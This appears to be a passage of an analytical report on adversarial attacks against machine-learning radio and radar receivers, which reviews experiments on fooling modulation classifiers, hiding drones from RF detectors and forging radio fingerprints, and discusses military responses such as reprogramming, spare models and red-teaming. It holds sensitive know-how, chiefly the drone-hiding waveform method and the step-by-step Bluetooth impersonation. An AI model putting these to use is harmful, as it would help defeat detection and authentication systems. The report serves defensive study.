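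In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Sandler, Relich and colleagues used software-defined radios to test attacks on modulation classifiers. They knew the target network and computed universal perturbations in advance, so the transmitter only had to add stored numbers to its signal. To make the perturbations work over a physical channel, they had to include random phase shifts when designing them.

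When one radio sent both the signal and the perturbation, increasing the distance from 1.2 to 4.9 metres weakened reception by 11.8 dB but changed the classifier's accuracy by less than 1 per cent. We'd expect this, because both left the same antenna and weakened together. Gaussian noise of equal power and a copy of the perturbation with its values in random order both did little damage.

The researchers then sent the perturbation from a separate radio at random times, a technique they call "smart jamming", and it was only moderately less effective. But a cable kept the two radios' clocks in step, which an enemy couldn't arrange. At their carrier frequency of 5 GHz, clocks that differ by one part in a million produce frequencies 5 kHz apart. A block of 1,024 samples lasts about a tenth of a millisecond at 10 million samples per second. By the end of the block, the perturbation would have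 shifted by half a cycle relative to the signal, which reverses its sign.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, attacked over the air instead of through a cable. Their target was a neural network that a base station uses to predict the channel to a client device from the client's signals. The attacker had one antenna and was not synchronised with the base station or the client. It listened to the base station's transmissions to estimate the channel between itself and the base station, then designed a perturbation to suit that channel.

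In tests with the client at 16 positions in a laboratory, the attack lowered the quality of the predicted channel by 4.1 dB on average, compared with 2.1 dB for Gaussian noise. A universal perturbation that ignored the radio channel did about as much damage as noise. Against a second network, which locates devices indoors, the attack added 71 cm to a typical error of about a metre, while noise added 2 cm. The attack's advantage over noise varied widely between the two models.

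Computing a perturbation took 13 seconds or more on a modest graphics processor, which is fast enough for an attacker who stays still. But at 5 GHz, moving an antenna by about 3 cm can change an indoor channel substantially, so a moving attacker's perturbation would be out of date before the computation finished.

### Hiding a drone from a radio detector

In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues attacked a drone detector, which has a more obvious military use. The detector turns received samples into a spectrogram, an image of frequency against time, and a neural network draws boxes around the transmissions of each type of drone. The attacker wants the detector to miss one type but still report the others.

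The researchers began with a short waveform and repeatedly added it to recordings at random time shifts. At each step, they adjusted the waveform to lower the network's confidence in the target drone while keeping its other outputs unchanged. A separate transmitter plays the finished waveform in a loop, so it doesn't need to be synchronised with the drone.

Before transmitting anything, they tested the method digitally on five detectors, with the perturbation 10 dB below the drone's signal. Average precision measures how well a detector finds the target without raising false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score. The table shows the range of the detectors' scores for one drone, the Mavic 2 Zoom.

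| Attacker's knowledge | Average precision |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90–0.98 |
| Gaussian noise of equal power | 0.90–0.98 |
| Full knowledge of the detector | 0–0.08 |
| Substitutes for all five designs | 0.23–0.54 |
| Substitutes for the other four designs only | 0.33–0.64 |

Results for other drones were less consistent. Even when the attack on the Mavic Pro used substitutes for all five designs, two of the detectors still scored about 0.9.

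Gazit and colleagues then transmitted the waveform based on all five substitutes, with the Mavic 2 Zoom 3, 5 and 7 metres from the receiver. Three of the five detectors missed at least 99 per cent of the drone's signals at every distance. A fourth did the same at 5 and 7 metres but missed 72 per cent at 3 metres. The fifth missed 88 to 91 per cent. Without the attack, none had missed more than 10 per cent. During the attack, the detectors still found most signals from other drones, missing between 3 and 18 per cent.

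This is strong evidence that a weak, unsynchronised signal can hide a drone from a learned detector. But the drones were idle in an office, and the target stayed on one known channel. The researchers also adjusted the transmitter so the perturbation arrived at the intended strength. They tested Gaussian noise only on stored recordings, so they never compared the transmitted attack with any kind of jamming.

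The over-the-air results look better than the digital ones partly because they use a different measure. Over the air, a detection with a confidence below 0.4 counted as a miss, whereas weak detections still count somewhat toward the average precision used for the digital results.

### Forged and blurred fingerprints

Recent attacks on radio fingerprinting, which identifies transmitters by their hardware imperfections, vary widely in realism. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, a universal perturbation made a classifier misidentify 81.7 per cent of packets from low-power LoRa radios. The perturbation was 18 dB weaker than the signal, and noise of the same strength caused almost no errors. The attacker had designed it using different devices and a different type of neural network from the target's.

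However, the researchers added the perturbation to the processed image that enters the classifier, after the receiver had removed most of the channel's effects. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an antenna could deliver the perturbation. They did leave the beginning of each packet unperturbed, to allow for the time an attacker would need to detect the packet. An attacker who synchronised with packets like this did better than one who transmitted continuously without synchronisation.

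In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that authenticates Iridium satellites by their fingerprints. An attack signal 30 to 40 dB weaker than the satellite's made the system reject half of genuine messages. Earlier researchers had needed Gaussian noise only about 3 dB weaker than the satellite's signal. The attacker had the model's parameters and could time the signal to arrive with each message, but did not match its phase. The team tested the attack with recorded messages and a channel emulator, which imitates the effects of a real radio path, rather than over the air.

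Some of the most effective signals were bursts at the transitions between symbols, some resembled QPSK, and others resembled a single-tone jammer. Smailes and colleagues note that these signals are similar to known ways of jamming the decoder. As in Xie and colleagues' attack on a demodulator, an optimiser had partly reproduced structured jamming, and the saving of 27 dB or more is again relative to random noise.

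Impersonating the satellite was harder, because the attacker had to cancel the imperfections of its own radio. The researchers trained a neural network to do this and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system is set to accept false messages as often as it rejects genuine ones. In a clear channel, the rate rose from 26 to 40 per cent (guessing would give 50 per cent). In a channel with no line of sight, it barely changed.

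Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Replicating the Signature*, had more success with a method that looks less like an adversarial attack. They impersonated Bluetooth devices over the air, without access to the victim's receiver or classifier:

1. The attacker records the target device with its own receiver.
2. A neural network estimates eight imperfections in the device's hardware, such as its frequency error and the imbalance between its I and Q parts.
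3. The attacker generates a new message of its choice with the same imperfections and transmits it.
4. In an optional last step, the attacker adds a small perturbation computed on a substitute classifier.

Albousayri and Hamdaoui report that this attack beat existing attacks' rate of successful impersonation by over 80 per cent. Ordinary perturbations could also produce a chosen false identity, but only with many more bit errors in the message.

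The first three steps are a careful forgery, which doctrine would call imitative deception. The forgery already works without the perturbation, which only refines it. These steps don't exploit any weakness specific to the victim's model, so a classical system that compared the same imperfections should also accept the forgery.

### Misjudging the distance

A separate emitter must also deliver the right amount of power to the victim's antenna. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) simulated an attacker whose signal fades on the way to a modulation classifier. A weak perturbation computed without allowing for the fading had almost no effect. An attacker who knew the channel but not the exact signal did better than attackers who knew only the channel's general statistics.

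Sinha and Soysal, in *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, simulated an attacker who knows those statistics but has to guess the distance. Suppose the attacker expects the receiver to be 10 units away and transmits at 4 dB, the power needed to match the noise there. The attack would need 26 dB at 64 units and 30 dB at 100 units. An attacker who doesn't know the receiver is farther away still transmits at 4 dB, and the classifier works almost normally. Underestimating how quickly power falls with distance has the same effect.

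Most of this isn't specific to machine learning. Under the same assumptions, any jammer's signal weakens by about 27 dB when the distance grows tenfold, and a conventional jammer would also fail if its operator misjudged the distance. But the operator can more easily build in a large safety margin, because they usually aren't trying to keep the jamming hidden.

Both simulations may also exaggerate the difficulty. They allow fading to change each sample separately. If those changes are independent, they scramble the perturbation far more than a real channel would, because a real channel often changes very little during a block of 128 samples.

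### What a deceptive jammer needs

A deceptive jammer isn't easy to build or use, so the perturbation's demands are only a disadvantage where they are greater.

| Requirement | Deceptive jammer against a radar | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Delays accurate to a fraction of a microsecond | Close alignment for a perturbation that fits one block; little or none for a universal one |
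| Geometry | A copy stronger than the echo to capture a range gate, usually sent from the target | Enough power at the receiver, and a channel that preserves the pattern |
| Intelligence | The waveform, which a DRFM can record | A good substitute for the model and for the processing before it |
| Feedback | The radar may visibly start searching again | Often none, since many targets only listen |

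The universal perturbation has a timing advantage because Gazit and colleagues' waveform worked in a loop, while a pull-off jammer has to respond to every pulse. Even a perturbation that has to be computed for current conditions can be ready in time. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) describes a Wi-Fi transmitter that alters the known symbols in its packets so that an eavesdropper can't infer people's movements from changes in the channel. A trained network computed each alteration in 0.6 milliseconds, within the 20 milliseconds available.

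A drone that carried its own perturbation transmitter would keep the power ratio between its signal and the perturbation nearly constant wherever it flew, just as a jammer aboard an aircraft keeps its false echo close to the real one. An emitter elsewhere would have to adjust its power as the drone moved to maintain that ratio.

The perturbation's greatest disadvantage is how much the attacker must know about the victim. A radar has to transmit the waveform that a DRFM needs, but a learned receiver never transmits its model. Liu and colleagues could estimate the channel because their base station transmitted regularly, whereas a passive drone detector or eavesdropper might not reveal even its position. The attacker would have to rely on a substitute model, which can make the attack much weaker. In the drone results, an attack with full knowledge reduced the detector's score to almost nothing,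 but one without the right model design left between a third and two-thirds of it.

### Testing the perturbation's advantages

A weaker emitter is harder to locate. In open space, its detection range grows with the square root of its power, so the 27 dB that Smailes and colleagues saved would make that range more than twenty times shorter. An attacker who doesn't know the distance to the receiver would have to transmit more power and lose some of this benefit. To reach a receiver that might be anywhere from 10 to 100 units away, Sinha and Soysal's attacker would need an extra 26 dB. A noise jammer would need the same margin, so the perturbation would still take less power than noise, but its own power would no longer be low.

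Repetition also helps the defender. Gazit and colleagues' waveform repeats about every half millisecond. A defender who found that interval and corrected for clock differences could average 100 repetitions in about 50 milliseconds. This would strengthen the waveform by 20 dB relative to anything that doesn't repeat with it, so a waveform that started 10 dB below the drone's signal would end up 10 dB above it. The attacker could change waveforms regularly, but would have to design more of them.

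The claim that friendly users suffer less has better support, but only because the perturbation is weak. It does at least as much harm as noise of equal power. Sandler and colleagues found that a perturbation 14 dB below the signal raised the bit error rate by up to 1 per cent more than equally strong noise did. Friendly users benefit because the perturbation can ruin the classification with less power than noise would need. Similarly, Smailes and colleagues' signal could disrupt the fingerprinting system at a strength far below what the message decoder could tolerate.

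Stronger perturbations disrupt communication more. When the Wi-Fi transmitter's perturbation was only 2 dB below the signal, the eavesdropper could do no better than guess. At 4 dB below, 99.7 per cent of packets arrived correctly, and at 3 dB below, 96.3 per cent did. The altered symbols spoiled the receiver's estimate of the channel, so the errors were concentrated in a few packets. The same number of errors spread evenly would have ruined most of the packets.

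A victim may also fail to notice a perturbation in a single signal. In the RAND audio test, a simple statistical analysis clearly separated the recordings with static, low volume or a low sampling rate, but the gradient-based perturbation was much harder to pick out. The corner reflectors, by contrast, were conspicuous, because bright spots in a radar image attract attention.

However, a universal perturbation can leave an obvious pattern over many signals. Sandler and colleagues' perturbations pushed the classifier towards a small set of wrong answers, whatever the true modulation was. In the LoRa experiment, a strong enough perturbation made every packet appear to come from the same one of ten devices. The error rate levelled off at 90 per cent because that device's own packets were still classified correctly. An operator who saw all ten radios identified as one would have good reason to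 investigate. The drone attack is subtler because it removes detections, but a simple energy detector would still show the transmissions that the network had missed.

The last claimed advantage is that one design can work on every copy of a model. This should be true of exact copies whose receivers process signals in the same way, because they share the same parameters and so the same weaknesses. An enemy who captured one drone detector could design a waveform for all identical detectors. A design works less dependably across different models, as the uneven results for different drones and detectors show. The advantage also isn't unique to adversarial perturbations, since a DRFM technique that works on one radar should also work on others of the same type with the same settings.

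These results suggest that the choice depends more on the attacker's purpose than on whether it owns a jammer. An enemy who wants to cut a radio link has little use for a perturbation that only misleads a classifier, because noise or structured jamming attacks the link directly. A perturbation makes more sense for a force that wants to hide its own transmitter from an automated listener, keep using the same band and avoid drawing attention.

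### Evidence of battlefield use

These experiments took place mainly in laboratories, offices and simulations, so they can't show whether any armed force has used a perturbation against a machine-learning radio or radar in combat. DARPA's statement about the lack of operational demonstrations suggests the technique is immature, but it doesn't address particular battles.

Such an attack would be hard to confirm. A successful perturbation might leave only a wrong label and a weak extra signal, and learned classifiers also make mistakes when not under attack. Both sides would have reasons to keep quiet, because the attacker would want the method to keep working and the victim wouldn't want to reveal that it had worked. The lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried.

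Investigators would need the raw samples and the exact version of the model in use. If they could isolate the extra signal, they could repeat Sandler and colleagues' control by adding it to clean recordings, first intact and then with its samples shuffled. If only the intact version caused errors, the errors would depend on the order of the samples as well as the signal's power. Investigators would still have to rule out accidental interference with a harmful structure.

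## What follows for fielding machine-learning perception in contested environments?

Detecting an attack is useful only if a force can respond. Armed forces already use electronic warfare (EW) reprogramming to respond when an enemy's signals change, and much of that process would suit a learned receiver. But the process starts when somebody notices the change, and a successful perturbation may go unnoticed.

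### How reprogramming works

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide reprogramming into four phases:

1. Intelligence staff collect signals and flag any that don't match what friendly equipment expects. They rule out errors in the collection, then work out whether the enemy has really changed a system or the system has merely malfunctioned.
2. Analysts report how the change affects friendly equipment, and the service component that uses the equipment decides whether to act.
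3. Engineers change the tactics, software or hardware, and verify the result in simulations, bench tests or trials on a range.
4. Units brief their crews on new tactics and install any new software or hardware.

Tactics usually change first, because software and hardware take longer. Crews might avoid a new threat until engineers have a software fix. Similarly, an operator who distrusts a learned classifier could ignore its output and go back to an energy detector or a human analyst. That works only if the unit has kept the detector and people who can use it.

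Some updates that used to take months now take hours. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the US Air Force used to update F-15s and B-52s every three months, and that Colonel Joshua Koslov, then commander of its 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, wanted to do it in three hours. In that time, a front-line unit has to send in its data, and the wing has to analyse it, decide how to retune the equipment and produce new mission data files. These files list known threats and countermeasures, in formats that differ from system to system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours* quotes Koslov in June 2024 as saying that more than half of the wing's 70-plus systems were near the target or had beaten it. Systems with decades-old electronics and custom software would be much harder to update that quickly.

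Aronson's *Rapid Raven 24-1* describes an exercise in which the wing tested itself. The exercise began with an emergency request for new files because of a complex new emitter, so someone had already noticed the threat before timing began.

### Editing a library and retraining a model

Retraining follows roughly the same steps, but most of them are harder.

| | Editing a threat library | Retraining a model |
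|---|---|---|
| Sign of a change | A signal with unfamiliar measurements | Wrong outputs, if someone recognises them as wrong |
| Data needed | Measurements of the new signal | Many labelled examples, with and without the attack |
| What to test | The new entry and any that resemble it | Every class, because they share the same weights |
| Risk of new errors | The entry may match innocent signals | Accuracy may fall on signals unrelated to the attack |
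| Undoing a mistake | Delete the entry | Restore the old model, which is still vulnerable |

Collecting the data may be easier than it looks. Once engineers have isolated an attack waveform, they can digitally add it to thousands of old labeled recordings, much as RAND did with corner reflectors.

Testing takes more work. Suppose a model recognises 50 types of emitter, and testers want to be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on each type is below 1 per cent. Even if the retrained model makes no mistakes, they need about 300 recordings of each type, or 15,000 in total. A computer can process those quickly, but people must first collect them in realistic conditions.

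Library changes can also cause errors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe "geographic tailoring", in which engineers adapt equipment to one region, usually by deleting library entries for threats it won't meet there. This speeds up processing and makes the display less ambiguous. Operators could adapt a learned classifier in a similar way, without retraining it, by blocking answers that make no sense in the region. An attacker would then have fewer wrong answers to aim for, though one plausible wrong answer may be enough.

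Pressure to retrain quickly could make retraining riskier. RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* finds that modern threats require much faster updates than the Air Force's reprogramming system was designed for, and studies technologies that could let aircraft reprogram themselves in flight. But validation takes time, and it is the step most likely to catch an enemy's attempt to poison the training data. An enemy might stage an obvious attack to provoke hurried retraining on signals it had prepared.

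### Noticing the attack

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues adapt a military model of decision-making, the observe-orient-decide-act loop, to attacks on AI. They estimate that developing a patch or new tactics takes days to weeks, but they don't estimate how long it takes to detect the attack. They call that time "highly variable" and say it depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, and statistical alerts. Detection is the least certain step and could easily be the slowest.

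If analysts review only what the models detect, they won't see the recordings in which an attack has hidden a vehicle. Suppose they also check one in every 500 rejected recordings at random, and the enemy perturbs 20 recordings a day so that the models reject them. An analyst will take 25 days on average to open one of these, and must still spot the mistake.

Decoys are easier to notice than attacks that hide things, because they produce false detections, which analysts review. Each one they identify is a new training example. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues conclude that a defender can start retraining on decoys immediately, whereas an attack that hides things can continue until someone happens to find it.

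The EW practice of flagging emitters whose measurements have changed may not help much either. A perturbation 10 or 20 dB below a familiar signal might leave the signal's frequency, pulse width and other measurements within their normal range. Defenders would do better to watch the model's outputs for odd patterns, such as a sudden fall in detections of one drone while an energy detector shows as much activity as before.

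Pooling data from many receivers would improve the odds of detecting an attack. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force's Crowd Sourced Flight Data programme is meant to gather data from joint and coalition aircraft and quickly turn it into updates. A waveform that looks like chance interference in one receiver's data might stand out if twenty receivers recorded it. However, few units keep raw samples of everything they receive, and without them the pool would contain mostly outputs the attack had already corrupted.

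### Keeping spare models in reserve

Another defence, similar to wartime reserve modes, is to train several models and hold all but one back. If an enemy steals the model in service, the defender replaces it with a spare, and the enemy loses its white-box attack.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested a version of this that they call shelved models. The defender divides its training data into equal parts and trains an independent model on each. With three parts, each model learned from only a third of the data, which made it more vulnerable to attack. The table compares these models with the single model from RAND's earlier image experiment, which was 73 per cent accurate without an attack.

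| Target model | What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One model, all the data | The model itself | 8% |
| One model, all the data | The training data and the design | 10% |
| One model, all the data | The training data only | 16% |
| One model, all the data | Neither | 18% |
| Shelved model, a third of the data | Neither | 10–12% |

Shelving protects against theft but makes the ordinary black-box attack more effective. Let p be the chance that the enemy steals the model in service. A single model's expected accuracy is 8p + 18(1 − p) per cent, compared with 10 to 12 per cent for shelved models. Shelving therefore gives better accuracy only if p exceeds a threshold of about 60 to 80 per cent, assuming that the defender always notices the theft in time to switch models. The researchers likewise advise shelving only when a white-box attack is very likely.

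A better spare might be a different kind of network trained on all the data. If the enemy stole the first model and used it to attack the spare, the closest case in the table is the attacker who had the training data but the wrong design, whose attack left the target with 16 per cent accuracy. That attacker's substitute was fairly similar to the target, so a spare that differed more from the first model could do better. But a model with 16 per cent accuracy is useless, and a spare only helps if the perturbation that defeats the first model doesn't also defeat the spare.

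The same study tried a defence closer to a secret key, which scrambled each image's pixels before the model processed them, in a way that would be hard for an enemy to copy. Attacks became much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model, but scrambling also reduced the model's accuracy by 20 per cent. Image networks rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which scrambling destroys. Radio networks rely on the order of samples, so they would probably lose a similar amount of accuracy.

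Reserve modes don't protect a radar for long once it starts using them. Aronson presents rapid reprogramming as the answer to reserve modes, so they stay useful only until the enemy has recorded them and updated its files. A spare classifier could last longer because it transmits nothing for the enemy to record. The enemy may keep sending the old attack waveform without realising that it no longer works.

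A force that wants this benefit can't store the spares on equipment the enemy might capture. It would have to send them out when needed, possibly through jamming. C4ISRNET quotes Koslov on the same problem with mission data. He wants backup links and a way to track which units have the latest files. Learned receivers need the same tracking, because a commander who doesn't know which version each unit has can't tell which units are vulnerable.

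### Combining sensors

Comparing several sensors seems an obvious defence, because a perturbation designed for a radio classifier won't fool a camera. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues recommend this defence but also show how it can fail.

Suppose three sensors each miss a target 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misses it only 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three tend to fail on the same targets, the vote still misses close to 10 per cent. A force could instead act whenever any sensor reports a target, which would cut the miss rate to 0.1 per cent if errors are independent. But if each sensor also independently raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of empty scenes, this rule would produce false alarms in 27 per cent of them, and an enemy could use decoys to push that rate much higher.

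The study's main evidence on sensor fusion is a crash in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. By the study's count, two of the three sensor types failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too.

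An attacker could exploit the same flaw, although nobody attacked the car. A perturbation that made a classifier alternate between labels could keep a tracker from building up an object's history, even if the classifier was often right. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues recommend that fusion software keep a running model of the objects around it and match each new detection to that model, regardless of the detection's label. Uber made a similar change, and US accident investigators reported that the new software would have avoided the collision.

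Combining observations over time has the same weakness as combining sensors. The researchers calculate that if an attack succeeds on 99 per cent of video frames, a model processing 30 frames per second would still recognise a vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. They acknowledge that this assumes errors in different frames are unrelated. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. A looped radio waveform may likewise fool a classifier on block after block.

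### Simple checks beside the model

A classical check such as an energy detector can be useful even though it can't distinguish one drone from another. But in a crowded band, something is nearly always transmitting, so the detector's alarm would mean little.

Checks based on hand-designed features look less promising. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues suggest research on systems that combine neural networks with such features, but they cite work in which the features were vulnerable too. In radio, cumulants were also vulnerable. Using a different kind of classifier doesn't help much if the attacker can account for it when calculating the attack.

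The best checks measure something the attacker can't change without defeating its own purpose. For example, a drone that sends video to its pilot has to radiate energy. A perturbation from a separate emitter usually arrives from a different direction than the signal it covers, so a receiver with several antennas may be able to separate the two. Checking direction wouldn't expose a self-protection attack, in which the signal and the perturbation leave the same antenna.

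### What SABER is testing

DARPA's SABER programme aims to find out how much damage such attacks could do outside the laboratory. Its premise is that the risks to military AI remain largely unknown without operational demonstrations. The programme's call for proposals, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, asks for a team to assess the effects of "vulnerabilities unique to the use of AI".

The programme is building a red team, a group that imitates an enemy to find weaknesses. It will combine physical objects such as printed patches with adversarial perturbations, cyber intrusions and EW. Bastian complains that most academic researchers ignore physically possible attacks and study the model instead of the whole system. His list of places to attack includes the scene where a force collects training data, the sensors, the links that carry their data, the database and the model itself.

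Two exercises are planned, each lasting nine months. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle that drives itself over rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The drone is especially relevant because its designers are adding AI to protect it from EW, so that it carries on by itself if jamming cuts the link to its pilot. The red team can therefore use ordinary jamming to cut off the pilot, then attack the perception that replaces the pilot.

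DARPA scores the red team with

R = 1/(aP + bT + cC).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal, an attack cuts a vehicle's speed to 40 per cent of normal (P = 0.4), T is 0.5 and C is 0.6. The score, R, is then 2. In each exercise, the target is for the third of four experiments to score 20 per cent higher than the first, which here means 2.4. The team could reach that by cutting T to 0.4 and C to 0.45, without slowing the vehicle any further. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more damaging attack, although cheaper, faster attacks are more likely.

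DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team will work with different levels of access to the target, from full knowledge to almost none. The team will also test poisoned training data and how hard its attacks are to detect. Improving the target's defences is outside the programme's scope, but the red team will share what it learns with the developers.

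DARPA doesn't appear to have published any exercise results by early December 2026. Companies were still announcing contracts that year, including BAE Systems in February (Military Aerospace, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026) and Kitware in May (Kitware, 2026). SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of preparation before the first exercise. If the schedule began with those contracts, the first exercise would end between March and June 2027. The public may learn little even then, because much of the work is secret and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish.

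The results may also have limited relevance to learned radio receivers, because neither exercise includes a modulation classifier or a radio-based drone detector. The ground vehicle has cameras, thermal sensors, lidar, radar and GPS, while the drone relies on cameras and perhaps a thermal sensor.

### Who has to test, and who responds

US guidance on testing military AI has expanded since late 2024. The Department of Defense manual *DoDM 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For developmental testing, which comes earlier, the department issued the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The autonomy guidebook's methods include adversarial testing, continuous testing and runtime assurance,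 which broadly means monitoring a system in use and intervening if it behaves unsafely. In March 2026 the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, added a manual on developmental testing for cyber threats, as Jamison (2026) reports in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*.

The department may not be able to carry out the testing it requires. In March 2025, three months after the department issued its operational testing manual, Bastian said that no part of it had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams, or a place for them to practise combined attacks. The department's page on *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that methods and tools are still emerging and that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

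Guidance from outside the Pentagon is more general. NIST's taxonomy gives testers a common vocabulary for attacks and defences, but it is voluntary and sets no standard for military receivers. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to testing the security and robustness of military AI throughout its life, without prescribing how.

If a perturbation fools a receiver in the field, at least three groups will each have part of what is needed to diagnose and fix the problem. The EW staff can look for the extra signal. The cyber staff can investigate whether someone stole the model or tampered with its data. The software developers, who may work for a contractor, have the training set and know how to retrain. An unexplained wrong label might come from interference, an intrusion or an ordinary bug, so each group could reasonably assume that the problem belongs to another.

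Such confusion already exists without learned receivers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Risks Defeat By Neglecting Information Warfare* summarises a RAND study which found that the Air Force had never formally defined roles in information warfare, which includes cyber and spectrum operations. In April 2026 Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, told reporters that the Army was in the "very nascent stage" of learning to defend its AI, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

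Electronic warfare reprogramming offers a partial solution. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make the service component that uses the equipment responsible for choosing a response, no matter who discovers the threat. The same rule would give one commander the authority to take a suspect model out of use before specialists agreed on the cause.

### When every receiver has the same weakness

Sharing a model across a fleet saves money and makes updates easier. DARPA's RACER programme, for example, produced off-road driving software that includes neural networks and can run on several kinds of vehicle. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that DARPA considers the software ready for military programmes and commercial use. SABER's first exercise apparently uses a RACER vehicle, so any weakness the red team finds could affect many other vehicles.

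Average accuracy doesn't reveal this danger. Suppose an enemy has a 5 per cent chance of finding a waveform that defeats any given model. If twenty receivers use twenty unrelated models, the enemy will defeat one of them on average, and the chance that all twenty fail is practically zero. If they share a model, the average is still one, but the chance that all twenty fail together is 5 per cent.

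Threat libraries create a similar risk, because every aircraft with the same files will miss the same unlisted radar. A shared system also lets engineers send one fix to everyone. Defenders can find gaps in a library beforehand more easily than gaps in a model, which only show up when someone searches for them with an attack. For a library, an analyst can compare the entries with a list of known enemy radars.

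Using several models would reduce the risk only if they failed on different signals. The same perturbations fooled two learned decoders that shared a training set-up, which suggests that changing the design may not be enough. Each additional model also needs its own testing and updates.

### Is existing EW discipline enough?

The case for relying on existing practice rests on a lesson that Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues draw from the Second World War, when equipment often failed and the side that reacted faster gained the advantage. They also found that attacks designed to hide objects were mostly impractical. On this view, a force that records signals, validates changes and distributes updates quickly mainly needs to apply its existing practices to its machine-learning models, rather than create a separate discipline for them.

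SABER is based on the opposite view, that nobody knows the risks of these systems until a skilled team has attacked them. Reacting quickly is little use against an attack that goes unnoticed, and a shared weakness could cause damage across a fleet before anyone reacts. Engineers can't identify a network's weaknesses by reading its weights, so they have to measure those weaknesses by experiment.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues themselves recommend that the Defense Department measure how well attacks work on the models it uses, and reproduce published attacks to find out which ones matter. They report that they couldn't reproduce some of these attacks. Testing before deployment gives some idea of how easily an enemy could find an unknown attack, and EW discipline provides a good response once an attack is known.

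A useful test of a learned receiver would give the testers the model's parameters, since an enemy might capture a receiver. They would compute a universal waveform, transmit it from a separate unsynchronised emitter, and find the lowest power at which the classifier fails on each class. They would repeat the test with noise and with the best structured jamming they could devise. If the waveform needed about as much power as the jamming, existing EW planning would probably cover the risk. If it needed a hundredth of the power, the commander would know not to let the classifier make important decisions alone.

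Retraining could change the test result, so the testers would have to run at least a shorter version of the test after every update. That would be hard to fit into three hours. In an emergency, a commander might have to choose between a model with a known weakness and a new one that testers have not had time to attack.
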